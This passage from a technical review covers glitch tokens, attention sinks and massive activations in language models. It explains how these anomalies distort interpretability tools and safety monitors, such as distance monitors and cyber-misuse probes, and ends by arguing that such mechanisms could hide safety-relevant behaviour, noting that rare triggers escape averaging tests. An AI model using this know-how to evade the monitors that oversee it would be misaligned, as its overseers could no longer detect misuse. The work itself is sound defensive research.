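Land and Bartolo turned this explanation into a detection method. They first convert each vocabulary entry to text and tokenise that text again. If this doesn't return the original token alone, the entry is unreachable, meaning that no text produces it. They set these entries aside, along with those that contain only part of a character.

They then rank the remaining entries by how under-trained they look. If a model has separate input and output tables, the indicator is the length of the input embedding. If it has a single table, they average the rows of some entries known to be unused, call the result $u$, and compute each row's cosine distance from it:

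$$C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i\cdot u}{\|w_i\|\,\|u\|} .$$

A small distance means the row points in the direction shared by absent tokens. The final step is to test the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. A token is confirmed as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 per cent on all the prompts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
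|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |

Land and Bartolo checked the indicators against real token counts in OLMo, whose training data is public. The indicators tracked how often each token had appeared, from absent to very common. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed 191 as anomalous, and about 175 of those were in the top 2 per cent ranked by the indicators. The 2 per cent cut-off probably misses many more anomalous tokens in Qwen1.5 32B, where 83 per cent of the candidates failed the test.

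OLMo reuses the tokeniser of GPT-NeoX, which EleutherAI built from the same dataset it used to train GPT-NeoX. Only 10 candidates failed in GPT-NeoX, compared with more than 170 in OLMo, which was trained on different data. This strongly supports the mismatch explanation, but a mismatch can't be the only factor, since Gemma 2B has almost four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B with a vocabulary of the same size.

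### Searching by behaviour

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 tokens across three vocabularies, or 4.3 per cent. They sorted the tokens into five types by form, and the models' responses into another five. The most common responses were misspellings and random characters, not the ominous replies that made glitch tokens famous.

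They also proposed GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of glitch tokens in the embedding table. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, object that such methods assume glitch tokens have a particular kind of embedding. Their own method looks for tokens that make the model uncertain when it has to repeat them, as measured by the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v\mid t)\log P(v\mid t).$$

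If the model is sure of the next token, this is 0. If it gives 1,000 tokens equal probability, it is about 6.9. Computing it for every entry would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts from one token, takes its 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding table and uses the gradient to estimate their entropies:

$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla_e H(t_0)\cdot(e_t - e_{t_0}).$$

It tests the eight highest-ranked tokens, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy and repeats the process. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it on three different prompts.

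In ten models, the first 2,000 tokens that GlitchMiner tested included 980 glitch tokens on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method and 93 for GlitchHunter. Its advantage over Land and Bartolo's method varied widely between models. It found 532 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, almost three times as many as their method did. The difference was small in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, at 516 to 496, and GlitchMiner found slightly fewer in Qwen2.5-7B, at 1,839 to 1,893. Glitch tokens had higher entropy on average than other tokens, which fits the guess about near-ties in davinci-instruct-beta. A search for uncertainty could miss tokens that a model misreads with confidence, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" may have been one, since ChatGPT reliably replied "distribute".

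### Repair, and how common glitch tokens are now

An obvious repair is to delete the rule that merges smaller tokens into the glitch token. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3.8-27B in *GlitchPatch*. The deletions fixed 41 per cent of glitch tokens but broke 6.5 per cent of normal ones, because the tokeniser builds some normal tokens from glitch tokens, such as "Infrastructure" from "rastructure".

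GlitchPatch, published in October 2026, replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text before the input reaches the model, without changing the tokeniser. It chooses the sequence in advance by searching for candidates and testing up to eight of the most promising in full prompts. Normal tokens keep their usual encoding, so none of them can break when tested individually. Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85 per cent of glitch tokens, compared with 71 per cent for GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained module to the model; 58 per cent for GlitchEdit, which blends a faulty embedding with those of normal neighbours; and 25 per cent for GlitchProber, which adjusts activations.

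These repairs also test whether untrained embeddings explain the misbehaviour. GlitchPatch changes only how the tokeniser divides the text, so when it works, the fault must lie in the vocabulary entry. Spelling glitch tokens out in single characters or bytes also replaces them with familiar pieces, but it repaired only about half of them in the three models tested. Some models evidently also struggle with unusual splits or with the tasks themselves.

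The table gives the share of each vocabulary that failed Tang and colleagues' tests. The last column is the share of all failing tokens that failed only at counting characters.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails any of three tasks | Fails only counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9% | 13.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 13.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 17.2% | 24.7% |
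| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 19.5% | 29.5% |

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of that fortyfold difference must come from the definition, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown. Giving the right token a probability below 1 per cent on every prompt is a far more serious failure than miscounting its letters once.

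Glitch tokens may help people get around a model's safeguards, but they also cause ordinary errors. When asked about "fortawesome", an icon library whose name is a single token, one model described a game about building forts. When five models were each tested on a sample of 2,000 glitch tokens, they failed on 71 per cent of the tokens when asked to answer a question about the thing named, copy the text or complete a code identifier.

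Only individual reports of glitch tokens exist for the leading closed models. Tang and colleagues cite some for GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the GPT-6 report describes an endless repetition loop, which could have other causes. A new tokeniser can remove old glitch tokens and introduce others. Land and Bartolo found that strings which confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, while the vocabulary introduced with GPT-4o contained under-trained phrases from Chinese advertisements. Willison (2025) pointed to similar cases in DeepSeek-V3 and R1, such as " Nameeee", which the models took for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

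### Tokens that are hard to classify

A glitch token is usually both under-trained and disruptive, but an entry can be one without the other. Command R has over 1,400 emoji entries that are unreachable, meaning that no text can produce them. They are clearly untrained, but they can't disrupt ordinary use because the model never receives them. Unreachable entries aren't always untrained, though. OLMo's vocabulary has more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of these appeared in its training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in the tokeniser software.

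Jamba's start-of-text marker fails Land and Bartolo's test more badly than almost any glitch token, although nothing is wrong with it. The marker appeared often in training, but only as input, and the model gives it a probability of about one in 100 million even when prompted to repeat it.

Rare tokens that received some training are harder to classify. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". It answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". If that translation is right, GPT-5 had learned roughly what the token means but not which word it is. The fragment "ysics" is a milder case. The model has seen it many times, nearly always as part of "physics", and completes it to the full word.

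The case for calling a token a glitch token is weakest when it fails only the counting task. Tang and colleagues include such tokens, arguing that at least 80 per cent of each vocabulary passes, so failure isn't a general inability to count. But long or unusual tokens can be hard to count however often they appeared in training. A better test would compare each token with the same text split into other tokens, and call it a glitch token only if the failure then disappears.

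### Inferring training data

A token's embedding depends on the training text, so it can reveal something about that text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the open model's tokeniser extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and Finke reports that GPT-5 uses the same base vocabulary. Outsiders can therefore look for odd tokens in the open model's weights and try them on the closed models.

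Finke found about 936 entries in gpt-oss with very short embeddings. Nearly all were reserved markers or bytes that valid text doesn't contain, as the under-training account predicts. But phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites had unusually long embeddings, so ranking by length would have classed them as well trained. Finke doesn't explain this, but the Adam optimiser may be the cause. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which is close to zero for a token that has been absent for a while, so each rare appearance can produce a disproportionately large update.

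Finke then asked OpenAI's models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and to name their language, four times each. Claude 4, used as a control, was always right. The OpenAI models consistently recognised some tokens but never recognised others. The number that identifies a token doesn't indicate its spelling, so if a model translates the token correctly, it almost certainly appeared in the model's training data.

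This is good evidence that the models saw these phrases, but not that OpenAI trained them on adult websites. The tokens the models recognised tended to have more search hits on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448. GitHub hosts lists of such phrases for content filters to block. As Finke acknowledges, the correlation could also just mean that the recognised phrases are more common everywhere.

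### Why "distribute"?

The under-training account predicts that " SolidGoldMagikarp" will cause trouble in a model trained without it, but not that the model will reply "distribute". A commenter on the follow-up post asked another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for words associated with the token, and the list began with "disperse", "allocate" and "circulate". Two models, given different tasks, treated the token as if it meant "distribute". This suggests that the association arises where the models interpret the token's embedding, rather than from an error in choosing the output.

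The association probably predates the training that made these models follow instructions. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that GPT-3 models respond to anomalous tokens in correlated ways, and that instruction-following versions share these quirks with their base models. The correlation was reliable enough to identify the base models of several instruction-following versions.

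No one knows why the word was "distribute". Perhaps the token's nearly random vector happened to be one that later layers treat like words about distribution. Or the token may have picked up a faint meaning from a few appearances in training. The second explanation fits " gmaxwell", the name of a Bitcoin developer, which text-davinci-003 correctly associated with cryptocurrency. It fits " attRot" less well, because the model associated that token with gods and mythology, though it is a variable name from a space-flight game. Outsiders couldn't look for nearby words in the embedding table because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's weights. With an open model, researchers could leave a token out of training and repeat the run with different random initial values. If the odd reply changed each time, chance would be the better explanation.

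The prompts also caused some of the strange output. One commenter gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language and asked how the language's inventor might describe itself. The model wrote about a powerful being that could spread its code across the universe. When the commenter removed only the tokens from the prompt, the model still wrote about a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose.

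Other patterns have no such simple explanation. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15 per cent of davinci-instruct-beta's many thousands of replies to anomalous tokens contained " newcom", a token the model could repeat without difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-J never showed this pattern. Replies could also change within weeks. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT at first replied "Followers", and a couple of weeks later "406".

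## How the anomalies distort interpretability tools and monitors

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens when an assumption about embeddings failed. Most tools for inspecting or monitoring a model rely on similar assumptions about its vectors. Attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions break several of these assumptions, often with no visible sign of an error.

### Similarity between vectors

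The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It is calculated from the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. One very large coordinate can supply nearly all of that sum, although people who use the score to compare meanings assume that it reflects the whole vector.

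*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports that in the last layer of XLNet, a language model of BERT's generation, one of the 768 coordinates averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two unrelated tokens both have exactly 180 in the large coordinate, it adds 32,400 to the numerator of their cosine similarity, and the products of the other 767 coordinates mostly cancel out. Each vector's squared length is about 32,400 + 455, so the similarity is 0.986. If the second vector had the same ordinary coordinates as the first but with every sign reversed, the similarity would still be 0.972, so pairs whose ordinary coordinates range from opposite to identical all score between 0.972 and 1.

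The average similarity between randomly chosen tokens in layer 11 of XLNet was 0.98, and one coordinate accounted for 99.6 per cent of it. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 also had a few dominant coordinates. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, had none.

A large coordinate that never varied would do limited harm, because the most similar pairs would still score highest. To test whether the most dominant coordinate affects which pairs look similar, Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and checked how well the new similarity scores predicted the old ones. The new scores explained 3 per cent of the variation in the old scores in XLNet's last layer and 5 per cent in layer 11 of BERT, so which pairs look similar in those layers depends almost entirely on one coordinate. The dominant coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation,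 and they were mostly not the ones whose removal changed the models' predictions most.

Their remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a sample of text. Similarities then agreed better with human judgements of related words. Standardising works better for outlier dimensions, which are large for every token, than for massive activations. If a coordinate is 2,557 at the first of 128 tokens and about 0.2 at the rest, its standard deviation is about 225. After standardisation, the first token still stands out with a value of about 11, and any differences among the other 127 shrink to almost nothing. Leaving the first token out of the sample avoids this.

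### How sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The hope is that each feature corresponds to a concept people recognise, so that they can read what a model is processing and steer it by turning features up or down. Leaving out some learned offsets, a common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-\mu))\big), \qquad \hat x = \mu + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

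Here $x$ is the vector and $\mu$ is the average vector. The encoder matrix gives every feature a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the highest scores, say the top 64. The SAE then multiplies each feature's direction $d_j$ by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. An SAE has more features than the vector has coordinates, so that each feature can specialise.

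Researchers commonly judge SAEs in two ways. They measure the share of the vectors' variance that $\hat x$ reproduces, and they gauge a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsen when they set the feature to zero. They assume in the first case that a small total error means a small error in everything that matters, and in the second that an important feature belongs to the model and is not an accident of one SAE's training.

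Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both assumptions in ten models, from the 6-layer Pythia-70M to the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. For each model, they trained several SAEs on the middle layer, with different random starting values, and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. This direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. Massive activations can easily produce such a share because one very long vector outweighs all the others, which is much the same reason they make the middle layers look compressed.

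### What 99.96 per cent leaves out

Let $w$ be the main direction's share of the total variance $V$. Split the SAE's squared error into a part along that direction, $E_1$, and a part outside it, $E_2$. The unexplained fractions, overall and outside the main direction, are

$$U = \frac{E_1+E_2}{V}, \qquad U_{\text{out}} = \frac{E_2}{(1-w)V}.$$

SAEs reproduce the main direction almost perfectly, because an error there is very costly. If $E_1$ is negligible, dividing one fraction by the other gives

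$$\frac{U_{\text{out}}}{U} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

Suppose the variance is 1,000 units and 999 of them lie along the main direction. An SAE that reproduces those 999 units but only half of the variance in the other directions still explains 99.95 per cent of the total.

Something close to this happened in Qwen2.5-7B, where $w$ was 99.888 per cent, which gives a factor of about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction. The formula matched the measured ratios to within 0.2 per cent.

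In the table, a feature counts as recurring if an SAE trained from another starting point has a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The last two columns give the share of the 50 most important features that recur, before and after Delisle and Tan's correction.

| Model | Variance in main direction | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside it | Top 50 recurring | After correction |
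|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in a second run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. This is surprising because features that the model depends on should be easier to find again.

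### Why the most important features don't recur

Many different sets of features can reproduce a single direction. Let $v$ be the main direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and give an SAE two features on either side of $v$:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u .$$

If both features are equally active, their $u$ parts cancel and only $v$ is left. Another SAE can do the same with a different $u$, and the two SAEs then have no feature in common. TopK limits how many features are active, not how strongly they activate, so it doesn't favor one solution over the other.

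The same example shows that such features seem so important because removing one can do more damage than removing both. To reproduce a signal of size $a$ along $v$, each feature needs an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$. If one is removed, nothing cancels the $u$ part of the other, and the squared error is $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which is $8.3\,a^2$ at an angle of 80 degrees. Removing both features loses the whole signal, but the squared error is only $a^2$.

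Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of the features in use, and at most 2.6 per cent of the tiles recurred. To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, they removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside the main direction. In four models, this did 88 to 100 per cent as much harm as removing the whole feature.

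They also penalised the total size of the activations. In the example, two features at 80 degrees need a total activation of $5.8\,a$, while a single feature along $v$ needs $a$, so the penalty should favour the aligned feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top features that recur from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and changed sparsity and error by less than 1 per cent. But partly aligned features still made up 73 per cent of the top 50, so the penalty seems to have worked mainly by leading separate runs to similar tiles.

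### The correction and its limits

Their correction, called bypass, removes the main direction from the vectors before training the SAE and adds it back to the SAE's output. As the table shows, this made the top features much more reproducible. It reduced the error outside the main direction by 33.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models. When the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-7B's vectors with the SAE's version, prediction loss rose 44 per cent less with bypass than without it. For SAEs that are already trained, they suggest excluding features with any noticeable alignment to the main direction from the importance ranking. With those features excluded, 77.5 to 96 per cent of the top 50 recurred.

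Delisle and Tan tested how much this matters for steering. They chose five of the top 50 features and copied their activations from one sentence into another, to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". With the ordinary ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5-7B. With aligned features excluded, it worked in 9 per cent of cases in GPT-2, 32 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and 4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, which is still unreliable. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 65 per cent of the time with either ranking.

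The bypass also does not repair SAEs in general. With it, the Qwen2.5-7B SAEs still missed 21.8 per cent of the variance outside the main direction, and across models only 44 to 68 per cent of all features recurred. In another test, one language model described the top features and a second tried to predict from the descriptions where they would be active. With the bypass, these predictions improved in five models but got worse in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some problems with SAEs may be unrelated to massive activations. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 and found that steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context.

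Delisle and Tan call the variance outside the main direction "content variance", which suggests that the main direction has no content. Their data support this for only some models. They replaced each token's value along the direction with the average for its position in the text. Llama 3.1 8B predicted text as well as before, so the direction gave it no information beyond position. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from about 13 to 85. That model's massive activations are not confined to the first token, so an average for each position can't reproduce them.

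The confound is weak where no single direction dominates the variance. The two Gemma models have plenty of reproducible top features, as does the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the main direction accounts for 11 per cent of the variance. Leaving out the first token cuts the main direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

Short texts also make the confound look larger. Delisle and Tan cut texts off at 128 tokens, so first tokens made up an unusually large part of their data. For a publicly released Pythia-160M SAE, the understatement factor was 8.1 with 128-token texts and 1.5 with 2,049-token texts. The importance rankings also depend on the first token. With the same GPT-2 SAEs, 70 per cent of the top 50 features recurred when the researchers ignored the first token's prediction loss, compared with 5.5 per cent when they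 included it.

Developers of public SAEs have mostly dealt with the problem by excluding special tokens, normalising each vector or discarding the longest ones. The median factor is between 1.02 and 1.05 for Google's Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it is 98.8 on all tokens, but only about 1.03 in early and middle layers after removing the 0.8 per cent of tokens whose vectors have extreme lengths. Qwen Scope's developers also left these tokens out of training. The headline score is therefore accurate for ordinary tokens, but a dictionary trained this way can't be trusted to describe the excluded ones.

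### Features that track length

Very long vectors distort SAEs even when no single direction dominates. An ordinary encoder's score is an inner product, $\|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w_i)$, so it grows with the vector's length as well as its alignment with $w_i$. If $\|w_i\| = 1$, a vector of length 100 with a cosine of 0.2 scores 20, while a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 9. RMSNorm rescales vectors before they reach the model's own blocks, so this difference in length doesn't affect what the blocks compute.

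Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced this score with

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x,w_i) + b_i ,$$

where training sets the exponent $a$. At $a=1$ this is an inner product, and at $a=0$ length has no effect. Starting from 0, the exponent settled at about 0.26 in Qwen3-8B. At that value the well-aligned short vector in the example scores about 1.6 and the long one 0.7, before the constants. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

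Both kinds of SAE explained 77 per cent of the variance, but they learned different features. Across eight tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, the best single feature was right 66.7 per cent of the time with the standard score and 81.3 per cent with separate exponents. Only 8,661 features appeared in both dictionaries. The standard SAE had 55,789 others, and 86 per cent of their activations fell on the longest quarter of the vectors. That quarter includes many more vectors than the few attention sinks in each text, so excluding sinks would not solve the problem.

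Those features may still be meaningful. A language model judging whether features were interpretable approved about a fifth of them in each SAE, and Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that the length-tracking features may represent something their tasks don't measure. Length also has an indirect effect in the model, because adding a given vector changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. This effect was small in the layer of Qwen3-8B they studied, where swapping the directions of two tokens' vectors changed the predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

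The advantage varies by model and task. It was only 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. The standard SAE was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to every other token, but a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. Reading the map as a picture of what influenced what can therefore be misleading. Suppose a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to the opening marker, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10 per cent to "Winter", whose value vector has length 10. The marker contributes a vector of length 0.08 and "Winter" one of length 1. The marker contributes about a twelfth as much as "Winter", even though it has eight times the weight on the map.

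Deleting the sink's column and rescaling the remaining weights can make a head that is practically off appear to concentrate on one word. If a head gives 98 per cent of its attention to a sink and 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per cent to three words, rescaling turns the last three into 75, 15 and 10 per cent. It is better to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, preferably after applying the head's output matrix to that vector, without rescaling the results. Even then, a large contribution need not be informative, since the broadcast-like sinks that Fesser and colleagues tested added much the same vector for every image.

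Models with gated attention have cleaner attention maps because most of the sinks are gone, but the maps may be more misleading. In an ungated model, heavy attention to a sink is at least a sign that the head is off. An output gate can switch a head off while it still attends to meaningful words, and the map doesn't show the gate.

### Edits that wreck the model

Model editing changes a fact that a model has learned without retraining it. A well-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the last matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a store of associations. The matrix receives a vector $k$ that represents the subject, such as "the United States", and returns a vector that helps the model produce the associated fact. (ROME calls $k$ a key, but it has nothing to do with the keys in attention.) To make $W$ return a new vector $v_*$, ROME adds

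$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W\bar k)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top} k},$$

where $\bar k$ is the average of the subject's key after several random prefixes and $C$ is a matrix computed from many other keys. The formula calls for $\bar k$ in the denominator as well, but the official code used $k$, the key of the subject without a prefix. This is harmless if a subject has nearly the same key with and without preceding text.

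*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) investigated why a single ROME edit sometimes destroys a model. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the destructive edits had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. A first token's key is very different from the keys of later tokens, so $k$ and $\bar k$ had little in common and the denominator in ROME's update formula was tiny. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for destructive edits and 9.60 for normal ones, making the weight change hundreds of times larger. Perplexity rose from 69 to as much as 26,085.

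With $\bar k$ used throughout, the edit did not break the model, but it succeeded in only 5 per cent of these cases because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the abnormal key. When Yang and colleagues also put random text before the test prompts, the success rate rose to 100 per cent, but the edit still failed for most rewordings of the prompt.

Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B avoid the problem because their tokenisers add an opening marker, which takes the first position. Without the marker, they collapse too. Llama 2 7B also had 21 destructive edits, out of 21,919 in the dataset, whose subjects end with a full stop. Yang and colleagues did not explain these failures, but massive activations are a likely cause. In this model, the first full stop in a text has massive activations and later ones don't. A subject's full stop would be the first in the text when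 the subject has no prefix, but often not when it has one, so the two keys would again be very different. This would also explain why the same 21 edits did no harm in the four other models tested, if those models treat full stops differently.

### Monitors based on distance

Companies also use internal activations to monitor their models for misuse. One kind of monitor, which needs no examples of misuse, records typical activation vectors from harmless text and raises an alarm when a new vector is too far from their average. This works only if the distance reflects all the coordinates that might change.

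Suppose 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.2 on harmless text, and one outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 5. A harmful request shifts 100 of the ordinary coordinates by 0.4 each, which adds 16 to the squared distance from the average. Without the outlier dimension, the squared distance on harmless text would have a standard deviation of about 3.6, so the request would stand out by more than four standard deviations. The outlier dimension raises that standard deviation to about 36, so the request stands out by less than half a standard deviation. Dividing every coordinate by its own standard deviation brings the margin back to more than four.

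A massive activation distorts distances far more, even though it varies little relative to its size. The largest one in Llama 2 7B has a standard deviation of 141, so it contributes about 20,000 to the average squared distance, while all the ordinary coordinates in the example together contribute about 164. A distance measured at that token would therefore mostly reflect relatively small fluctuations in a single coordinate.

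### Trained probes

Most monitors of this kind are probes, small classifiers trained on labelled examples. A linear probe takes a vector $x$ that the model has already computed, calculates $s = w\cdot x + b$, and raises an alarm if $s$ exceeds a threshold. Because $x$ is already available, a probe uses very little compute compared with having a second language model read the conversation.

Unlike a plain distance measure, a probe can learn to ignore an uninformative coordinate by giving it a weight near zero. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, emotion and news topics from the activations of eight models, with and without the main direction. Removing the direction never changed average accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction holds nearly all the variance, accuracy was 86.2 per cent with it and 86.3 per cent without. These categories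 are easier to recognise than harmful intent, but the result is good evidence that a dominant direction doesn't by itself spoil a trained probe.

Combining information across a text's tokens is riskier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averages the linear score over all tokens. After training on short prompts, it missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long prompts. An obvious reason is that a few harmful tokens barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands.

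Massive activations could add to the problem by making a text's average activation depend on its length. If the first token has a value of 2,557 at some coordinate and the others are near zero, the average at that coordinate is about 40 in a text of 64 tokens and 2.6 in a text of 1,000. A probe trained on data in which attacks tend to be shorter or longer than harmless prompts could learn to use this difference, and would then fail when lengths change. Outsiders can't check whether this happened in Gemini because Google has not released its weights.

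Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution, but a single token can then determine the result. If a probe gave the opening marker a score of 3 in every text, the result could never be below 3, and the monitor would miss any attack whose other tokens all scored less. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study first computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks. An abnormal first token can affect at most the ten windows that contain it, although the researchers chose the design to handle long texts, not sinks. Their formulas apply the probes directly to the model's internal vectors, with no rescaling step.

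*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that does rescale activations. The probe monitors Beam, a model from Reflection AI. It applies RMSNorm to the vector from each layer it reads, because Beam's own blocks do the same. It then projects the result to a smaller vector and passes that to a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the conversation. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7 per cent.

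RMSNorm corrects for differences in length between tokens, so a vector no longer gets a high score just for being long. It leaves outlier dimensions in place. A coordinate 60 times as large as the others is still 60 times as large after normalisation, so the learned projection has to compensate. At a token with massive activations, RMSNorm also shrinks the ordinary content to almost nothing, so the probe receives little more of that content than the model's later blocks do. This doesn't settle whether anything relevant to safety could be stored there.

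These results show that probes can work well in models of the kind that usually have such anomalies, but they don't show how many attacks a probe misses because of the anomalies. The main comparisons in both papers vary how a probe combines tokens, and Alfano and colleagues use the same normalisation in all the designs they compare. A direct test would train otherwise identical probes with and without the first token, and with and without standardised coordinates, and compare the attacks they miss. This would not take much engineering. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on live models. A configuration file sets the layers and token positions that each probe reads, so leaving out the first token would only mean changing that file.

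## Whether these mechanisms could hide safety-relevant behaviour

Leaving the first token out of a probe's input is harmless only if that token holds nothing relevant to safety. The argument that it might, or that another of the anomalies might, has four premises:

1. The anomalies strongly affect what a model writes.
2. Common inspection tools leave them out or measure them badly.
3. They can carry information that varies with the input.
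4. Training, or an attacker, would put safety-relevant behaviour there.

If all four are true, a model could do something dangerous because of a mechanism that its developers' tools don't register.

Most of the evidence bearing on this argument shows something weaker than concealment. A mechanism *correlates* with harmful output if it behaves differently when the output is harmful. It *causes* harmful output if changing only the mechanism changes how harmful the output is. It is *exploitable* if someone can use it to make the model misbehave. It *conceals* a behaviour only if the behaviour depends on the mechanism and, for that reason, a tool that would otherwise detect the behaviour misses it. A mechanism can cause harm without concealing anything, since the harm may be obvious to anyone who reads the output.

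### Constants, and the attention they receive

It is well established that massive activations strongly affect output in Llama 2 7B, whose performance collapses if researchers set four of them to zero. But gpt-oss has practically no attention sinks or massive activations, so for that model an argument from strong effects would have to rest on outlier dimensions or glitch tokens. A mechanism can also strongly affect output without carrying any message, just as a power cable keeps a computer running without storing its files.

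Fixing the massive activations at their averages barely affects Llama 2 7B's performance, so the model makes little use of how they vary. At an opening marker, they cannot vary with the user's request, whether it is harmless or harmful.

The massive activations at the first full stop or line break have nearly fixed proportions, so only their overall size can vary. RMSNorm removes most of that variation before it reaches later blocks.

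The averaging test is good evidence about ordinary text but can easily miss behaviour that has a rare trigger. Suppose some behaviour depends on how a massive activation varies but affects only one token in a million, and fixing the activation raises the loss at that token by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001, which raises a perplexity of 5.47 by about 0.00005.

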